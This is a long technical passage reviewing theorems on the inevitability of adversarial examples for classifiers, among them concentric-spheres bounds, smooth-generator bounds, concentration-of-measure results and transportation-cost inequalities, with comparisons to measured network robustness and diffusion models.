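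All of the measurements lay close to the bound, so the errors were about as far from a typical point as the geometry permits at a given error rate. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the decision boundaries were well behaved given the amount of test error, and that three very different architectures had boundaries with similar geometry. This is evidence against the idea that these networks were fragile because their boundaries were unusually jagged.

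The comparison covers only networks that made enough errors for random sampling to measure their error rates. Networks that became too accurate as training continued are missing from the graph. The quadratic network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ is far outside the measured range, and its observed distance is less than half of the maximum.

The measured distances may also be too large, since a gradient search can miss the nearest error. That would make the distances to a network's errors look closer to the bound than they are. Some measurements were slightly above the bound, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates.

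The quadratic network cannot reach the bound. It squares its weighted sums, so it gives the same answer for x and −x, and its errors must come in opposite pairs. If two opposite caps together cover 1% of the sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is about 0.08, compared with 0.104 for a single cap covering 1%. "Close to the bound" therefore allows for a gap of about 0.02.

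### Robustness depends on test error

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to defend against small perturbations on this dataset is to reduce the error rate significantly. The argument is strongest in the range where they measured the networks, because those networks' errors were already almost as far away as possible. Rearranging the errors without reducing their number could increase that distance very little. No defense that left the error rate at 1% could raise the average distance above 0.104.

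The conclusion is weaker for extremely accurate networks. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, a classifier's errors could in principle be more than twice as far away as the quadratic network's, with no change in test error. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it gives no method for achieving it.

The same inequality also applies to the set of correctly classified points. Suppose this set covers 99% of the inner sphere and errors make up the other 1%. Then at most about 0.03% of the sphere, or less than 3% of the errors, lies more than 0.05 from the set. At least 97% of misclassified points are within 0.05 of a correctly classified one, and at least half are within about 0.011. Nearly every error found by ordinary random testing is therefore an adversarial example for some correctly classified point nearby.

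Adversarial errors are therefore not a separate kind of error on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues infer that nothing marks an adversarial example as the product of tampering. With only two classes, reliably detecting every error is as hard as classifying every point correctly, because one could reverse the network's answer whenever a detector flagged an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the Gaussian version of the inequality to connect adversarial examples with errors on noisy images.

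### A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples here

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that the two spheres can be classified perfectly, for example by comparing the input's length with 1.15. In any number of dimensions, moving an input on either sphere by less than 0.15 changes its length by less than 0.15, so this classifier's answer stays correct.

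Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave out the condition that the classifier must make errors, and so does *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). It cites the spheres theorem among results that make adversarial examples "theoretically inevitable", and adds that for many such spaces there is "no classifier for the data distribution that achieves adversarial robustness". The paper's formal definition is narrower and covers only classifiers whose error rate is at least a set positive value.

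A robust classifier can also be learned from data on this problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method, which derives features from the distances between data points, gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest number of examples, even under attack. Nearest-neighbour classification, a simpler distance-based method that gives each input the label of the closest training point, fails. It tends to mislabel points on the outer sphere, because a typical one is about 1.64 from points on the inner sphere but 1.84 from other points on its own sphere.

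### Near an error, but not near the other class

The two classes stay the same distance apart as the dimension n grows. Every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer sphere, whether n is 3 or 500. The distance from a point to an error still shrinks as n grows, because the error set lies on the same sphere as the point.

Concentration of measure holds within each sphere but not across the pair, as with any two separated clusters, so expanding the outer sphere by 0.29 reaches no point of the inner one. Expanding an error set on the inner sphere by less than that can cover nearly all of the inner sphere, even if the error set has a far smaller probability than the outer sphere. A network's learned boundary can therefore pass close to almost every data point while the true class boundary stays well away from all of them.

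The theorem takes the error rate as given and doesn't explain why it is above zero. Gilmer and colleagues say their result reduces the question of why a model is vulnerable on this dataset to the question of why it makes a small number of errors at all.

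## What follows if images come from a smooth generative model?

Uniform points on a sphere don't resemble photographs, so the sphere theorem doesn't show whether image classifiers face a similar limit. Fawzi and colleagues replaced the sphere with a model of how images are produced, in which a generator g is assumed to turn a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image with n pixel values.

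The classifier h can be any function that gives each picture one of K labels. The in-distribution and unconstrained robustness of a generated picture x = g(z) are:

r_in(x) = the smallest ‖g(z + r) − x‖ for which h(g(z + r)) ≠ h(x)

r_unc(x) = the smallest ‖v‖ for which h(x + v) ≠ h(x)

The theorems assume that the generator is smooth:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

Here ω is an increasing function, called the modulus of continuity, that limits how much the picture can change when the latent vector moves a given distance. If ω(t) = Lt for some constant L, the generator is Lipschitz, and the picture changes by at most L times the distance the latent vector moves. People who build generators often check for smoothness by moving the latent vector along a straight line and seeing whether the picture changes gradually.

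### Why most pictures are close to a change of label

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the share of pictures with r_in at most η. Let Bᵢ be the set of latent vectors whose pictures h labels i, and let pᵢ be its probability. Define aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), so the latent vectors outside Bᵢ have total probability Φ(aᵢ). Let t = ω⁻¹(η), so moving a latent vector by a distance t changes its picture by at most η.

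For each class, the proof expands the region outside Bᵢ, which has probability Φ(aᵢ), to include every point within t of it. The expanded region has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The added points are the members of Bᵢ within t of the original region, so they have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).

Each of them has a latent vector with a different label within distance t, and smoothness puts the two pictures within η of each other. Its picture therefore has r_in ≤ η. The sets Bᵢ don't overlap, so the probabilities for the K classes add up:

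P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ)]

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L, ω⁻¹(η) is η/L. If no class has a probability above one half, Fawzi and colleagues simplify the sum to 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²). At η = 2L this is 0.83, so at least 83% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label. The original sum gives a tighter bound. At the same distance, it is 2(Φ(2) − ½), or about 95%, for two equal classes, and it is never lower than that under the same condition on class probabilities.

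Whether a change of 2L is small depends on the norm of the pictures. Suppose we rescale the pictures so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, which lies between √(d − 1) and √d. Then 2L is small only if L is much less than √d. For example, if d = 100 and L = 5, the change is about as large as the average norm of a picture.

Label changes get closer as the number of classes grows. With two equal classes, at least half of all latent vectors lie within 0.67 of one with a different label. For ten classes the distance is 0.36, and for a thousand it is 0.20. This happens because each class has a smaller probability when there are more classes, and a set with small Gaussian probability has most of its points near its edge. An earlier bound, which Alhussein Fawzi and two co-authors published in 2016, suggested the opposite. In the 2018 paper's explicit formula for K equal classes,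 one exponent mistakenly contains η where the proof requires ω⁻¹(η).

### Straight boundaries and checkerboards

Theorem 1 is exact when a classifier divides latent space into two halves with a flat boundary, z₁ = 0, and the generator always changes the picture by the full amount that ω allows. The latent vectors within t of the boundary then have probability 2(Φ(t) − ½), which is the sum in the theorem, so no classifier with two equal classes can be more robust on such data. The same boundary can be highly curved in pixel space, because g is usually far from linear.

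With three or more classes, no classifier reaches the bound exactly. Doing so would require every class to be a half-space, and three half-spaces can't divide a space without gaps or overlaps.

A classifier can do much worse than this if its regions form a checkerboard. Fawzi and colleagues cut latent space into unit cubes and gave neighbouring cubes opposite labels. A latent vector changes label when it crosses any face of its cube, and a d-dimensional cube has d pairs of faces. They prove that at least 1 − (1 − η)^d of latent vectors lie within η of a label change. For d = 100 and η = 0.05, this is more than 99%, compared with 4% for the flat boundary. Both classifiers split the probability equally between the two labels, so the difference comes from the shape of the regions. Fawzi and colleagues therefore recommend linear boundaries in latent space.

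### Pictures that the generator cannot produce

Theorem 2 shows that the limit on r_unc that holds for all classifiers cannot be much lower than the one on r_in, even though an unconstrained attacker has more pictures to choose from. Given any classifier h, define a new classifier h̃ that replaces its input with the nearest picture the generator can produce and then applies h. The two classifiers agree on generated pictures, so h̃ has the same accuracy and in-distribution robustness as h.

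Take a generated picture x and any array of pixels x′ that h̃ labels differently. Let y be the generated picture nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated picture, y is at least as close to x′ as x is, and the triangle inequality gives

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − y‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖

Since h labels y differently from x, ‖x − y‖ is at least r_in(x). Every such x′ is therefore at least r_in(x)/2 from x, so the unconstrained robustness of h̃ is at least half of its in-distribution robustness. The modification requires searching latent space to find the nearest picture to each input.

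### Shared perturbations and imperfect generators

Attackers often find that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Theorem 3 concerns two classifiers that disagree on a share of at most δ of generated pictures, as they must if each has an error rate of at most δ/2. Provided that no class is too large (its probability plus δ must not exceed one half), the share of pictures for which a single perturbation of size η changes both answers is at least

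1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ

The proof expands the set of latent vectors that both classifiers assign to classes other than i. For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and two classifiers with 1% error each, at least 79% of pictures have a perturbation of size 2L or less that fools both classifiers. The perturbation can differ from picture to picture, and the two classifiers may switch to different wrong answers. Fawzi and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of transfer between networks. However, it proves only that shared perturbations exist. This is weaker than what attackers observe, because an attack on one network could still find a perturbation that the other resists.

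Theorem 4 allows the generator to be inexact. Let δ now be the 1-Wasserstein distance between generated and real pictures, the average distance that pictures must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ω is concave, the average unconstrained robustness on real pictures is at most

ω(Σᵢ [f(aᵢ) − aᵢpᵢ]) + δ

where f is the standard normal density. The sum is 0.80 for two equal classes, 0.47 for ten and 0.28 for a thousand. To prove the bound, pair each real picture with a generated one at an average distance of δ. If the partner already has a different label, moving to it is enough. Otherwise, continue from the partner to the nearest generated picture with a different label. The endpoint is a generated picture that the real source might never produce, so the theorem limits r_unc and says nothing about r_in. It is informative only if δ is small compared with a picture's norm.

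### Tests on house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues compared the bounds with the robustness of trained networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, with 100 latent dimensions. They tested the networks on generated images, which did not need correct labels because only changes in the networks' predictions mattered.

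The table gives the distance within which a quarter of images change label. Latent distances are fractions of the average latent norm, and the others are fractions of the average image norm.

| Classifier | Test error | Latent distance | In-distribution distance | Unconstrained distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SVHN: two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
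| SVHN: ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10: upper bound | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, the bound is about 2.5 times the measured distance on SVHN and four to six times on CIFAR-10. In pixel space, it is about 11 times the measured distance on SVHN and 12 to 21 times on CIFAR-10. The latent bound is closer because it relies only on the isoperimetric inequality. The pixel bound also depends on ω, which describes the direction in which the picture changes fastest, and the shortest path to another label may lie in a direction where the picture changes slowly.

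In a rough comparison on SVHN, converting the latent bound into a pixel bound multiplies it by 22, but the measured in-distribution distances are only about five times the measured latent distances.

The pixel bounds are also estimates. For each of 100 random latent vectors, the researchers used gradient ascent to search within a given latent distance for the picture that differed most from the vector's own. They took a high quantile of these differences and subtracted the share of vectors above it from the theorem's guarantee. Gradient ascent can miss the largest difference, which would make the estimated bound too low. The measured robustness would be too high if the attack on the networks missed the nearest label change, which is also possible.

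On SVHN, the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness falls from about 8 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. Fawzi and colleagues connect this with the factor of 2 in Theorem 2, and suggest that the ratio approaches 2 as classifiers become more complex. The CIFAR-10 results don't fit that pattern, because the more accurate Wide ResNet has a ratio of about 30, compared with 21 for VGG. Theorem 2 applies to a specially modified classifier, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary network's ratio will approach 2.

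Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed pictures, made the Wide ResNet ten times as robust to unconstrained changes but only 1.4 times as robust to in-distribution changes, which result in pictures the generator could have produced.

Defenses have since improved. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using images and internal representations from diffusion models improved that training. The networks in the table are therefore a poor guide to how close the best current classifiers come to the bound.

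### The theorem also applies to the correct labels

Theorem 1 uses the prediction-change definition, which counts any change in the classifier h's prediction, so it also applies when h is the correct labelling. In that case, if the generator is Lipschitz with constant L and no class has more than half of the probability, at least 95% of pictures lie within 2L of a picture with a different correct label.

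A statement about mistakes requires expanding the error set, as in the sphere theorem. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove the inequality this needs in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*. For a Lipschitz generator and any set A of pictures,

μ(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + r/L)

If a classifier gets 1% of pictures wrong, at least half of all pictures lie within 2.33L of an error. With two equal classes, half of all pictures lie within 0.67L of a changed prediction. The bound on the distance to an error is more than three times as large, and it grows as the classifier improves.

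Human vision assigns labels to images, so Theorem 1 applies to it too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes also alter people's answers, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. With 100 latent dimensions, the bounds are large enough to avoid a contradiction with human robustness, but they warn that larger latent spaces could produce one.

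People's classifications of images appear to be less stable than most researchers had assumed. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered ImageNet pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, but changes of norm 30 designed with an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

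Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart on this scale, and a uniform mid-grey picture of the same size has a norm of 194. A change of 30 is therefore about 15% of the grey picture's norm, the same order of magnitude as the CIFAR-10 bound of 10%. A change of 30 is also much larger than the changes that fool ordinary networks. If most viewers agree that a picture now shows a different animal, its correct label has arguably changed and the viewers are right. On this reading, the dilemma's first option is less strange, because a change can be small in norm and still be easy to see. Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorems bound the norm of a change, and they leave open the problem of how visible the change is to people.

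The experiment allowed altered pictures that no camera could have recorded, so it is evidence about unconstrained robustness. Gaziv and colleagues also leave open whether every picture has such a neighbour.

The dilemma's second option is that the generator is not smooth. Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps by letting ω(0) be greater than zero, but the theorem then gives no guarantee about changes smaller than the jump. A generator that produced both concentric spheres would have to jump between them, so Theorem 1 doesn't conflict with the robust, perfect classifier for that task. Another example is a conditional generator, which uses a separate function for each class. Later researchers used such generators to estimate the limits on real datasets.

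Salmona and colleagues calculated how steep a continuous generator must be to keep two groups of data apart. To produce two equally likely Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, it needs

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/8σ²)

For σ = 1 and D = 20, L must be at least 5 × 10²¹. If the supports are completely separate, no finite L is enough. The theorem might therefore not apply to natural images if their classes form well-separated groups, but in 2022 the paper called this an open question. It suggested that images in datasets such as CelebA, a collection of faces, may not form such groups, because generators work well on those datasets.

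### Do diffusion models escape the dilemma?

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, using a network called a denoiser. The noise has as many numbers as the finished picture, 12,288 for a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, compared with 100 for the DCGAN. If L were 1 after rescaling, a change of 2L would be less than 2% of a picture's norm, and the dilemma would be severe. How severe it is therefore depends heavily on the value of L for the whole process, from noise to finished picture.

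*Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) gives conditions under which a deterministic version of the process is Lipschitz, so L can be finite. Samplers that add fresh noise at each step also fit the framework. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, treat such a sampler as one Lipschitz function of all the random numbers it uses. Their Lipschitz constant is a product over the steps, so it can grow quickly with the number of steps. A thousand steps that each stretched distances by 1% would give a factor of about 21,000.

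*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished pictures satisfy a form of concentration of measure if no sampling step increases the distance between two inputs. As partial evidence that this condition holds, it reports that the norm of the picture shrank at every step in a 64-by-64 ImageNet model. But a shrinking norm doesn't establish that neighbouring noise vectors stay close together. This kind of sampler also starts with noise whose standard deviation is far above 1, so L could be large when measured from a standard normal vector even if no step stretched distances.

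One result in the same paper casts doubt on whether more noise dimensions tighten the limit. Within each class of generated pictures, the variances along the principal directions followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i raised to a power between −1.4 and −1. If that law held across all 12,288 dimensions, the largest standard deviation would be about 32% to 57% of a picture's typical distance from its class average. A generator with Lipschitz constant L cannot produce a standard deviation above L in any direction, so for a generator of that class alone, L would have to be at least this large. A change of 2L would then be more than 60% of the typical distance, however many random numbers the sampler used.

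Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns a velocity field to carry noise to data. They show that, in an idealised version whose data lie on a low-dimensional surface, small changes to the starting noise die out in directions perpendicular to the surface and persist along it. Much of the noise vector then has little effect on the finished image, so a √d limit in which d counts every entry of that vector looks tighter than it is.

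Other results suggest that good diffusion models are steep. Salmona and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on well-separated clusters put less probability between them than other generators did, even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. They suggest that the full sampling process is much steeper than the network because it applies the network many times. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much the deterministic sampling process can amplify a small change in its input, which becomes large when the data form widely separated clusters.

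Measurements on ImageNet models suggest the same. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three generators at 19 noise levels, using 100 validation pictures at each. The Jacobian of a denoiser describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, and larger eigenvalues mean a stronger response. The better generators had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps. These figures describe single denoising steps in a compressed image representation, so they do not give L for the whole path from noise to pixels. But they suggest that generators have become less smooth as they have improved, which favours the dilemma's second option.

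## How far do the impossibility theorems reach?

In 2018 and 2019, other researchers extended the method behind the sphere and generator theorems to strings of bits, points in a cube and then any distribution with enough concentration of measure. Some of their proofs expand the classifier's error set, so those theorems apply only to imperfect classifiers. Other proofs expand the region the classifier assigns to other classes, and the resulting theorems hold even for a perfect classifier.

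### Strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits, and measured distance by the number of bits that differ. Their theorem holds for any correct rule and any classifier with some errors. On a sphere, the sets that grow most slowly are caps. Harper proved in 1966 that for bit strings they are Hamming balls, which contain every string within some number of flips of a central string.

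In the worst case for an attacker, a classifier's errors form a Hamming ball. If the ball is centered on the all-zeros string, the errors are the strings with few ones. For n = 10,000, the number of ones in a random string has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. If the error rate is 1%, the errors are the strings with fewer than about 4,884 ones, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, so an attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs with about 116 flips. The same number of flips is enough for any other error set of the same size.

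In general, for large n, the number of flips that raises the share of inputs within reach of an error from μ to μ′ is at most about

r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

Going from 1% to 50% takes 1.16√n flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes twice as many. For n = 10,000, that is 116 and 233 flips. Two random strings of this length differ in about 5,000 places, so 116 flips is little more than 2% of the typical distance between inputs. The formula relies on the central limit theorem. A weaker bound of √(n · ln(1/μ)/2) flips for reaching 50% holds for every n, and gives 152 flips for n = 10,000.

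The proof adds one flip at a time. Harper's inequality gives the smallest number of new strings that one flip can add to a set of a given size. The inequality also applies to the enlarged set, so after r rounds the set is at least as large as the original Hamming ball with its radius increased by r.

Errors in any other arrangement are at least as easy to reach, and often much easier. Each string has 10,000 neighbours one flip away, so if the 1% of errors were scattered at random, the chance that none of a string's neighbours was an error would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. All strings are equally likely, so these nearby errors are in-distribution adversarial examples, as on the spheres.

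### Any distribution with concentration of measure

An exact isoperimetric inequality is known for only a few distributions, but Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that an upper bound on the concentration function α is enough. Their two-step argument assumes that a classifier's error set E has probability greater than α(b) for some distance b.

Let E_b be the set of inputs within b of the error set E, and suppose it covered less than half of the data. The inputs outside E_b would then make up more than half, so expanding them by b would leave out at most α(b) of the data. But every error is more than b away from those inputs, so the expansion would leave out all of E, which has a probability greater than α(b). This contradiction means that E_b covers at least half of the data. By the definition of α, expanding E_b by a further distance b′ therefore leaves out at most α(b′) of the data.

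The result is most useful for normal Lévy families, where α(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) with the same constants k₁ and k₂ in every dimension n. In these spaces, half of all inputs lie within about √(ln(k₁/μ(E)) / (k₂n)) of an error. For a fixed error rate, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With distances suitably scaled, normal Lévy families include the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, Gaussian distributions, and random orderings of n items.

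Another example is any product distribution, in which the n coordinates are independent but may have different distributions. Distance is the fraction of coordinates that differ. An inequality due to Michel Talagrand gives k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 here. For n = 10,000 and a 1% error rate, changing 230 coordinates is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs, and changing 460 is enough for 99%. These figures are about twice those of Diochnos and colleagues, but they hold for independent coordinates of any kind, such as pixels with any range of brightness.

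Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the argument to training sets. An attacker who replaces on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can turn a modest chance of a given failure in the trained model into near certainty.

### Several classes on one sphere

In the concentric-spheres problem, each class has its own sphere. Shafahi and colleagues instead put all the classes on a single unit sphere and measured how unevenly each one is spread by V_c, the highest density of class c divided by the density of the uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole sphere has V_c = 1, and one spread evenly over half of it has V_c = 2.

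Let R be the region that the classifier labels c, and suppose that R covers at most half of the sphere. This can fail for at most one class. The theorem states that a random member of class c is either misclassified or within ε of a point with a different predicted label, measured along the surface, with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The proof uses the region outside R, which covers at least half of the sphere. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of this region leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. A member of class c is safe only if it lies in the part left out, because everywhere else it either has the wrong label or is within ε of a point the classifier labels differently. The density of class c is at most V_c times the uniform density, so the probability of drawing a safe point is at most V_c times the fraction left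 out. Subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's error rate. Suppose one class fills the northern half of a sphere in 500 dimensions and another the southern half. A classifier that checks the sign of the first coordinate makes no mistakes. The theorem still applies, with V_c = 2, and shows that more than 99.99% of points are within 0.2 of a point with the other label. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, where the correct label changes. Crossing the equator counts as a successful attack under the corrupted-instance definition, which Shafahi and colleagues use, but this classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

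### Images as points in a cube

If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, an image is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. The cube has no single family of slowest-growing shapes, so Shafahi and colleagues derived their inequality from the Gaussian one. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so this map is a Lipschitz generator with L ≈ 0.40. If a set fills half of the cube, the points within distance ε of it therefore fill at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube.

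The rest of the proof is the same as for the sphere. Let U_c be the peak density of class c, the highest value of its probability density, on a scale where the uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c, a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

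The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out. With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected formula gives 99.3%. A step of 1 is very small compared with distances in the cube. The cube's diagonal has length √n, which is 166 for a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, and two random points in that cube are typically about 68 apart.

However, a class with U_c = 1 looks like television static, with every pixel random and independent. A second class with U_c = 1 would have the same distribution, so no classifier could distinguish them. Separable classes must occupy different parts of the cube. If ten classes each fill a tenth of it evenly, each has U_c = 10, and the guarantee at ε = 1 drops to 93%. If a thousand classes each fill a thousandth, the formula gives no guarantee at ε = 1 but a guarantee of 99.97% at ε = 2.

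U_c can easily be much larger in high dimensions. If a class is uniform over a slightly smaller cube, with pixel values from 0 to 0.9, its peak density is 0.9 to the power −n, or about 10¹²⁶⁵ for the 96-by-96 picture. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 30, which is half the typical distance between two members of the class.

### Small changes to every pixel, or large changes to a few

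Many studies of image classifiers let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The cube bound stays the same for this kind of attack, but ε is now the limit on the change to each pixel. A value of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture, so only values far below 1 are interesting. At ε = 0.03, the inequality guarantees only that a set filling half of the cube expands to at least 53% of it.

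A simple example shows why a better general guarantee is impossible. Suppose a classifier only checks whether the first pixel's value is above 0.5. Each side of this threshold fills half of the cube. If no pixel can change by more than 0.03, either side expands to exactly 53% of the cube, however many pixels there are, because changing the other pixels has no effect. For half of all random pictures, the attacker has to change the first pixel by more than 0.25.

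A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 has the opposite weakness. The average of 27,648 independent pixel values varies so little between pictures that changing every value by about 0.0012 switches the label of half of all pictures. Both classifiers split the cube into equal halves, but the earlier one is roughly 200 times as robust to this attack.

The guarantee is stronger when there are many classes, because some class must then get only a small share of the cube. If a thousand classes are each spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube and the classifier is perfect, at least 22% of the members of each class have an adversarial example that changes no pixel by more than 0.03. At least 58% have one if each pixel can change by up to 0.1.

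An attacker might instead change only k of the n pixel values, but by any amount. Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, in which the probability that a member of class c is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − 2U_c · exp(−k²/n)

For n = 27,648 and U_c = 1, changing 383 values, or 1.4% of the picture, is enough for 99% of the class. The classifier that uses only one pixel is the worst possible defense against this attacker, who needs to change only that pixel. Against the brightness classifier, the attacker must change at least 33 values for half of all pictures.

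### A condition based on moving probability

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, brought the sphere, the cube and the generator under one condition, called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. It compares the distribution μ of one class with any other distribution ν in two ways. The first is W₂(ν, μ), the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. The second is the relative entropy KL(ν‖μ), which measures how easily a statistician could tell from samples that they came from ν and not μ. The condition is that, for some number σ and every ν,

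W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ))

The inequality means that a change to the distribution that is hard to detect statistically never requires moving the probability far. A class made of two clusters with a gap between them violates it for every σ. Moving a share δ of the probability across the gap gives a W₂ proportional to √δ, but the right-hand side is proportional to δ, which is much smaller when δ is small.

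The condition leads to a limit on robustness in a few lines. Let E be the errors in the class, and let ν be the class's distribution restricted to E. The relative entropy between ν and μ is then exactly ln(1/μ(E)). It is therefore possible to move the entire class into its own error set with a root-mean-square distance of at most

ε₀ = σ · √(2 · ln(1/μ(E)))

The average distance from a member of the class to the nearest error can't be greater than this. Dohmatob uses a longer argument that gives a slightly weaker bound on the average distance, ε₀ + σ√(π/2), but also bounds the share of the class that is safe from an attacker. For any ε above ε₀, that share is at most exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/2σ²). The published statement of the average-distance bound omits the 2 under the square root, although the proof includes it.

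σ acts as the noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class, it is the largest standard deviation in any direction. For a sphere of radius r, it is r/√(n − 1), and for a class that an L-Lipschitz generator produces from standard normal noise, it is L. On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.19 by Dohmatob's bound and 0.14 by the shorter argument. The exact isoperimetric inequality lowers this limit to 0.104.

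Dohmatob also states a corollary for attacks that limit the largest change to any feature, and its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This corollary is wrong, for the same reason that the one-pixel classifier is hard to attack. Suppose a class is standard normal in n dimensions and the classifier fails when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which gives a 1% error rate. To be misclassified, an average member of the class needs its first coordinate raised by about 2.33, however large n is.

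### The theorems side by side

| Theorem | Data | Distance | Definition | Conclusion | Applies to a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on two concentric spheres | Straight line | Error region | Average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Straight line | Prediction change | With Lipschitz constant L and no class above one half, at least 95% of pictures are within 2L of another label | Yes |
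| Diochnos and colleagues | Uniform bit strings | Bits flipped | Error region | With 1% error, half of inputs are within about 1.16√n flips of an error | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any normal Lévy family | The family's own, rescaled | Error region | With a fixed error rate, nearly all inputs are within a distance of order 1/√n of an error | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere | Classes on one sphere with peak relative density V_c | Along the surface | Corrupted instance | At most V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the class is safe | Yes |
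| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Classes in the unit cube with peak density U_c | Straight line | Corrupted instance | At most U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is safe | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues, few pixels | As above | Values changed, k | Corrupted instance | At most 2U_c · exp(−k²/n) of the class is safe | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy the transportation-cost inequality | Within the class's support | Corrupted instance | Average distance to an error is at most σ(√(2 ln(1/μ(E))) + √(π/2)) | No |

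The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues hold even for perfect classifiers. In the example of the two half-spheres, the classifier makes no errors and the theorem still applies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also describe the theorems this way, but Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, lists them among results that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error.

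### What can each kind of theorem explain?

The theorems that assume an imperfect classifier can explain why rare errors are close to typical inputs, but like the sphere theorem, they don't explain why the errors exist. They also apply to in-distribution adversarial examples, because errors outside the support have probability zero. Removing those errors from E leaves μ(E) unchanged, so the same bound applies to the errors inside the support.

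Theorems that apply to a perfect classifier can show that no training method will achieve a given level of robustness, because the classes are too close together or too spread out. In the cube theorem, the nearby point with a different label may be an image that belongs to no class, so it may lie outside the data distribution.

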